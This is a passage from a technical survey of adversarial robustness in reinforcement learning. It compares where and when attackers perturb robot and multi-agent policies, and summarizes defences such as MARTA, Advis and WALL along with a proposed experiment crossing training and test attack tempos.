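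The case against modelling location is that it adds many parameters and its results may apply to only one system. CyberStrike's observation contains 100 numbers, from which an attacker could choose 161,700 different sets of three, and the link between nodes 3 and 2 has no meaning outside that game. A tester could instead let the attacker change every input and agent. If the policy withstands the worst such attack, it also withstands attacks at any particular location.

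But few policies pass such a test, and a defender whose policy fails needs to know where to add protection. Second sensors, tamper-resistant links and human checks cost money, so the defender may be able to protect only a few places.

But a ranking of attacks does not directly answer this question. Let V(X) be the lowest return an attacker can force when it can reach only the locations in X. For a location i, two quantities matter:

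harm from attacking i alone = V(none) − V(i)

benefit of protecting i alone = V(all except i) − V(all)

Suppose that a false reading from either the camera or the distance sensor makes the five-step robot fall, and the attacker can strike only once. The robot loses 13 points if either sensor is attacked, but protecting only one gains nothing because the attacker can use the other. If instead the robot falls only when both sensors give false readings, attacking one alone does nothing, and protecting either one prevents the whole 13-point loss. Ranking the sensors by the harm from separate attacks would mislead a defender in both cases. Modelling location is therefore useful when protection is limited, provided the tests cover combinations of locations.

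### Whether rankings of weak points carry over

A ranking of weak points is more useful if it stays valid when engineers retrain the policy. Some weak points come from the environment, such as a bridge that is dangerous to any robot crossing it. Others come from the policy, which may rely heavily on one sensor and ignore another that a different policy would use.

The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that rankings carry over from one policy to another. Gross and colleagues retrained their taxi agent for 5,000 episodes while attacking the "done" flag. Attacks on the flag could then no longer trap a passenger, but attacks on any one of the other features changed the property's probability by 1, the maximum. Retraining therefore changed which features were vulnerable, even though the task was the same. The network that learned to find critical states from videos also failed to transfer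 to a different policy.

The CyberStrike study tested whether perturbations computed on one of five policies also worked on the others. Success depended mainly on the policy under attack. Perturbations computed on other policies never produced the intended action in either of the two policies trained with deep Q-learning. The same inputs might still be weak points for those two policies, because a perturbation designed for one network can fail on another that relies on the same input.

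A direct test would rank the locations for policy A and use that ranking to attack policy B, computing the perturbations on B itself. Let K_A be the set of j locations where an attack does most harm to A, and K_B the corresponding set for B. With V_B for the lowest return an attacker can force on B,

carry-over = [ V_B(none) − V_B(K_A) ] / [ V_B(none) − V_B(K_B) ]

A score of 1 means that A's weak points are as useful for attacking B as B's own. The tester should compare the score with the result for random sets of j locations. The tester should also rank A's locations twice, on separate episodes, to see how much of any disagreement is noise. A and B should differ in their random starting weights in some tests and in their training algorithm in others.

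If the scores stayed high across algorithms, a defender could choose which sensors and agents to protect before training the final policy. If the scores fell to the level of randomly chosen sets after ordinary retraining, the defender would have to repeat the ranking with every update.

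## Whether training against constant attack protects against timed attack

Adversarial training hardens a policy by attacking it while it learns, usually at every step. If defenders find the worst constant attack, the policy's return under that attack is a guaranteed minimum under any timed attack with the same per-step cap. But another policy might do much better against timed attacks.

Suppose the five-step robot can choose between three routes. One is the bridge route described so far. Another is a road with four ordinary steps, worth 1 point each. The third is a detour that earns 1 point in total, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can force the robot to take any action.

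| Route | No attack | Random forcing, α = 0.2 | One strike at the worst moment | Constant attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | 1.68 | −8 | −10 |
| Road | 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot trained without attacks takes the bridge, one trained against a single well-timed strike takes the road, and one trained against constant attack takes the detour. The detour protects the robot from the single strike, but it earns 2 points less than the road under that strike and 3 points less when nobody attacks. With random forcing at α = 0.2, the robot would also learn to take the road. At α = 0.05, the bridge is worth 4.16 and the road 3.8, so the robot would learn to take the bridge, where a single well-timed strike is disastrous.

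### An adversary that stops the system

Mguni (2019), in *Cutting Your Losses*, trains a controller against an adversary whose only decision is when to stop the system. If the adversary stops it at step k, the controller's expected return is

J(π, k) = E [ Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) + γᵏG(sₖ) ]

where the sum runs up to step k and G(s) is the payoff for being stopped in state s, usually a loss. The controller looks for the policy that maximizes J when the adversary picks the worst moment. If G also includes any reward from the stopping step itself, the value of a state is

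V(s) = min( G(s), max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] )

G can also describe a fault that leaves the system running. If a robot loses a motor, G(s) is the best return it can still get from s with its remaining motors. The controller therefore learns to avoid states where a failure would greatly reduce its return.

The adversary acts only once, so the state does not need to count remaining strikes. A shutdown is a harsher attack than a single forced error because it is permanent. On the road, one forced error takes away 1 point, while a shutdown at step 1 takes away all 4. A robot trained against shutdowns would therefore choose the detour.

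Mguni proves that the game has the same value whichever side commits to its strategy first, and gives an algorithm that learns the solution from simulated experience.

### MARTA: training a team against chosen failures

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams and lets failures recur. Its framework, MARTA, adds two learners during training, the Switcher and the Adversary. At each step, the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent for the Adversary to control. The Adversary acts either at random or as harmfully as it can, while the other agents follow their own policies and learn to cope. In one version of the algorithm, a fault continues until a random draw ends it, after one to two steps on average in the settings tried.

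The Switcher minimizes

E Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) + c · fₜ ]

where fₜ is 1 if an agent fails at step t and 0 otherwise. This is the price-per-attack model, except that the victims now learn too. In the three-route example, the robot learns to take the detour if c is below 1, the road if c is between 1 and 13, and the bridge if c is above 13, when even a strike on the bridge costs the Switcher too much. A designer who sets c too high therefore trains a robot that has never experienced the one strike that matters.

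The paper's convergence proof uses the value

V(s) = min( fault, normal )

Here "normal" is the best reward plus discounted future value that the whole team can obtain. "Fault" is c plus the same quantity when the Adversary picks the agent and action that hurt the team most and the teammates respond as well as possible. Mguni, Sun and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one such value and that tabular Q-learning converges to it. If the learner uses a linear combination of fixed features instead of a table, its error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, or about 7 times for γ = 0.99. The proofs do not cover deep neural networks.

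The theory has two weak points. The equation adds c to a value shared by both sides, although the team's own objective leaves c out. In the three-route example, this would make the robot take the bridge when c is between 12 and 13, even though the Switcher would still strike there. The proofs also assume that the process keeps returning to the same states and that the Switcher strikes only a finite number of times. If the Switcher had no budget and always struck in some recurring state, it would break the second assumption.

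A second version, MARTA-B, limits the total number of faults to n. It adds the number of faults remaining, y, to the state, and the paper proves that this version also converges. The variable y plays the same role as k in the budget equation. As written, the limit covers all training episodes together, so to prepare for three strikes per episode, a designer would have to reset y to 3 at the start of each one.

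In the experiments, faults during testing occurred at random, with a fixed probability at each step. The table gives the average return with and without MARTA for two standard team-training methods, QMIX and VDN. The fault settings differed between the two methods, so returns with and without MARTA should be compared only within the same method.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
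|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Collecting food | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Chasing an evader | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3m | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

MARTA improved the return in all 12 comparisons. The largest gain, 117% for VDN on 3m, is uncertain because it comes from three training runs and the baseline's standard deviation, 3.14, exceeds its average return.

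In Traffic Junction, the Switcher struck mostly at intersections, entrances and exits. In the chasing task, teams trained with the Switcher did much better than teams trained with faults at random moments. Choosing when faults occur during training therefore seems to help even when test faults come at random. But the paper does not report whether both kinds of training included the same number of faults, so a difference in fault frequency could explain part of the improvement. The main results also include no tests against an attacker that chooses when to strike, and no returns without faults.

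### Advis: training for a per-step cap

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, present one of the strongest recent defences against constant attack. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from episodes recorded without one. It

1. calculates bounds on what the policy could output for any observation within ε of the true one;
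2. uses the bounds to estimate the probability of each recorded action under attack, taking the lowest possible value for actions that turned out better than expected and the highest for the others;
3. multiplies each episode's return by a weight, the product over all steps of the action's probability under attack divided by its normal probability;
4. penalizes the policy if the weighted average return is too low.

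Suppose an episode contains two good actions, and an attack lowers the probability of each from 0.8 to 0.6. Each ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the weight is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If the attacker altered only the second observation, the first ratio would be 1 and the weight would be 0.75. Advis could therefore represent a timed attack by setting the ratio to 1 at every step without an attack, but Andam and colleagues always assume an attack at every step. Over a long episode, the product can become very large or almost zero, so they calculate it over shorter windows.

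Each policy was tested against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The attacker settings that did the most harm to one defence were often ineffective against another. Each cell of the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack.

| Training method | Half-cheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
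| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. Without an attack, its return was 16% to 28% lower than that of the best other method.

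Andam and colleagues also varied the per-step cap, which they call the attack budget. Under one type of attack, the walker's return with Advis fell from 3,190 at a cap of 0.05 to 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. Training for a small cap may therefore give little protection against an attacker who strikes less often but harder. However, these attacks came at every step, so the results do not show how much harm a few strong ones would do.

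*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), a later defence, reports returns with and without an attacker but keeps the same limit, requiring every altered observation to stay within ε.

### Choosing among several policies during use

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small set of policies and let the victim choose among them during use. They add one policy at a time, searching for a new policy and an attacker against which it outperforms every existing policy by as much as possible. In theory, they can stop once no new policy would improve on the best mixture of existing ones by more than δ against any attacker.

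During use, the victim picks a policy at random at the start of each episode and gives more weight to policies that have earned high returns. Suppose there are K policies, each episode has H steps, and rewards are between 0 and 1. Over T episodes, the expected shortfall per episode compared with the best single policy is at most

2H √( K ln K / T ) + δ

With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 20% of the highest possible return. Some environments would require an enormous set of policies. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct an environment with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls short by at least 1/4 against some attacker. On simulated robots, though, three policies were enough to beat earlier defences.

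The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR. "Attacked" is the return under the most harmful of four attacks.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | WocaR, attacked | Five policies, no attack | Five policies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

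The set did better both with and without an attack, so robustness does not always reduce ordinary performance. But the attacks may have been too weak to show the worst case. WocaR's return on the half-cheetah was 4,269 in these tests and −89 in later tests with the same cap by Andam and colleagues. They trained their own version of WocaR, so stronger attacks may explain only part of the difference.

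The victim needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy, which is far too long if the first strike destroys the robot. Choosing by average return can also favour a dangerous policy when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker makes one well-timed strike in a fraction q of episodes. The average return is 5 − 13q for the bridge and 4 − q for the road, so the victim would choose the bridge whenever q is below 1/12, despite occasional falls.

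Liu, Deng and colleagues also switched an attack on and off, either periodically or at random, while the victim adapted. On the ant task, the victim's average return stayed higher than with earlier defences. These tests vary when an attack is active, but the attacker does not pick the most damaging moments.

### Giving up less ordinary performance

Besides favouring safe but poor routes such as the detour, training against a strong constant attack can prevent learning altogether, because a robot that always falls gets no useful feedback. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* addresses both problems by weakening the attack wherever it would do too much damage. At each state, the attacker must leave a well-adapted policy able to earn at least

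(1 − α) · worst-case value + α · normal value

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, this gives −1 for the bridge, 2.4 for the road and 1 for the detour. If the values stay close to these minimums, the robot takes the road, just as it would after training against one well-timed strike. The same is true for any α between 0.25 and about 0.91.

This is a good argument against modelling tempo in training, since a weakened constant attack leads to the same choice. However, the defender cannot estimate α from the attacker's access or equipment, because α does not describe the attacker. If the attacker can strike at every step, the policy earns nothing on the road and the detour is better.

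The paper tests the method on the half-cheetah by varying the size of the perturbations in both training and testing. Policies trained at one size did well at that size, but their robustness carried over poorly to much smaller or larger perturbations. Training at randomly chosen sizes gave broader protection. Training against the adaptive attack with α = 0.6 gave better protection still at every size tested and preserved more of the ordinary return. Policies might specialize in one tempo in the same way, but this experiment did not vary tempo.

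### Which tempos researchers have compared

The table compares methods by when attacks occurred in training and testing. WALL, the defence in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains teams against the Wolfpack attack.

| Method | Attacks in training | Attacks in testing |
|---|---|---|
| MARTA | At learned moments | At random steps |
| Advis | At every step | At every step |
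| Set of policies | At every step | At every step, or switched on and off |
| Reward-preserving attacks | At every step, with varying strength | At every step |
| WALL | At planned moments | At random or planned moments |

The Wolfpack experiments come closest to a direct test. The next table gives the average share of games won on six StarCraft maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Wolfpack attack |
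|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attack | 99.3% | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Wolfpack attack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.4% |

Teams trained against random attacks lost more than a third of their games under the planned attack, while teams trained against the planned attack did well against both. The two attacks also differ in which agents they target, but a separate test on two of the maps changed only how the attacker chose when to attack, keeping the number of attacks the same. Training with planned timing again protected better against the planned attack than training with random timing.

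Teams trained against attacks that fell almost entirely on the most critical steps were less robust than teams whose attacker sometimes chose other steps.

None of these experiments trains one policy against constant attack and another against timed attack, then tests both policies on both tempos under the same cap. Given the earlier finding that policies hardened against ordinary capped attacks often fail under temporally coupled ones, training against constant attack cannot be assumed to protect against timed attack.

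### A grid of training and test tempos

The missing experiment would train one policy without attacks and one against each of five tempos:

- every step;
- every tenth step, like the periodic attacks of Zhang, Tan and colleagues;
- random steps, at an average rate of 10%;
- learned moments, up to 1% of the planned episode;
- learned moments, up to 10% of the planned episode.

Researchers would then test all six policies without an attack and under each tempo, with the same cap and the same method of computing perturbations. Let J(i, j) be the return of a policy trained on tempo i and tested on tempo j. Two differences matter most:

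loss under timed attack = J(timed, timed) − J(constant, timed)

loss without an attack = J(none, none) − J(constant, none)

For the robot with three routes and one strike, these differences are 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4. If the first difference were close to zero for both timed budgets on a range of tasks, defenders could train against constant attack and ignore timing. If it were large, they would need to include tempo in training. It could also be negative, because constant attack gives the policy more practice with false observations. To separate the effects of practice and timing, researchers should run the comparison once with equal training time and once with an equal number of attacked steps.

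Evaluators should train new test attackers against each finished policy, using many different settings. The constant attacker must be able to leave an observation unchanged. If a timed attack still does more harm, the policy's return under that attack should replace the constant-attack result.

The tasks should include one where a single error is fatal, one where the robot can recover, one where harm builds up gradually, and a grid world small enough to solve exactly.

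Testing six policies against five attack tempos would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours per task to test six policies against constant attacks. At the same level of detail, five tempos would take roughly 41,000 processor-hours per task, about half of what the MARTA experiments used in total.
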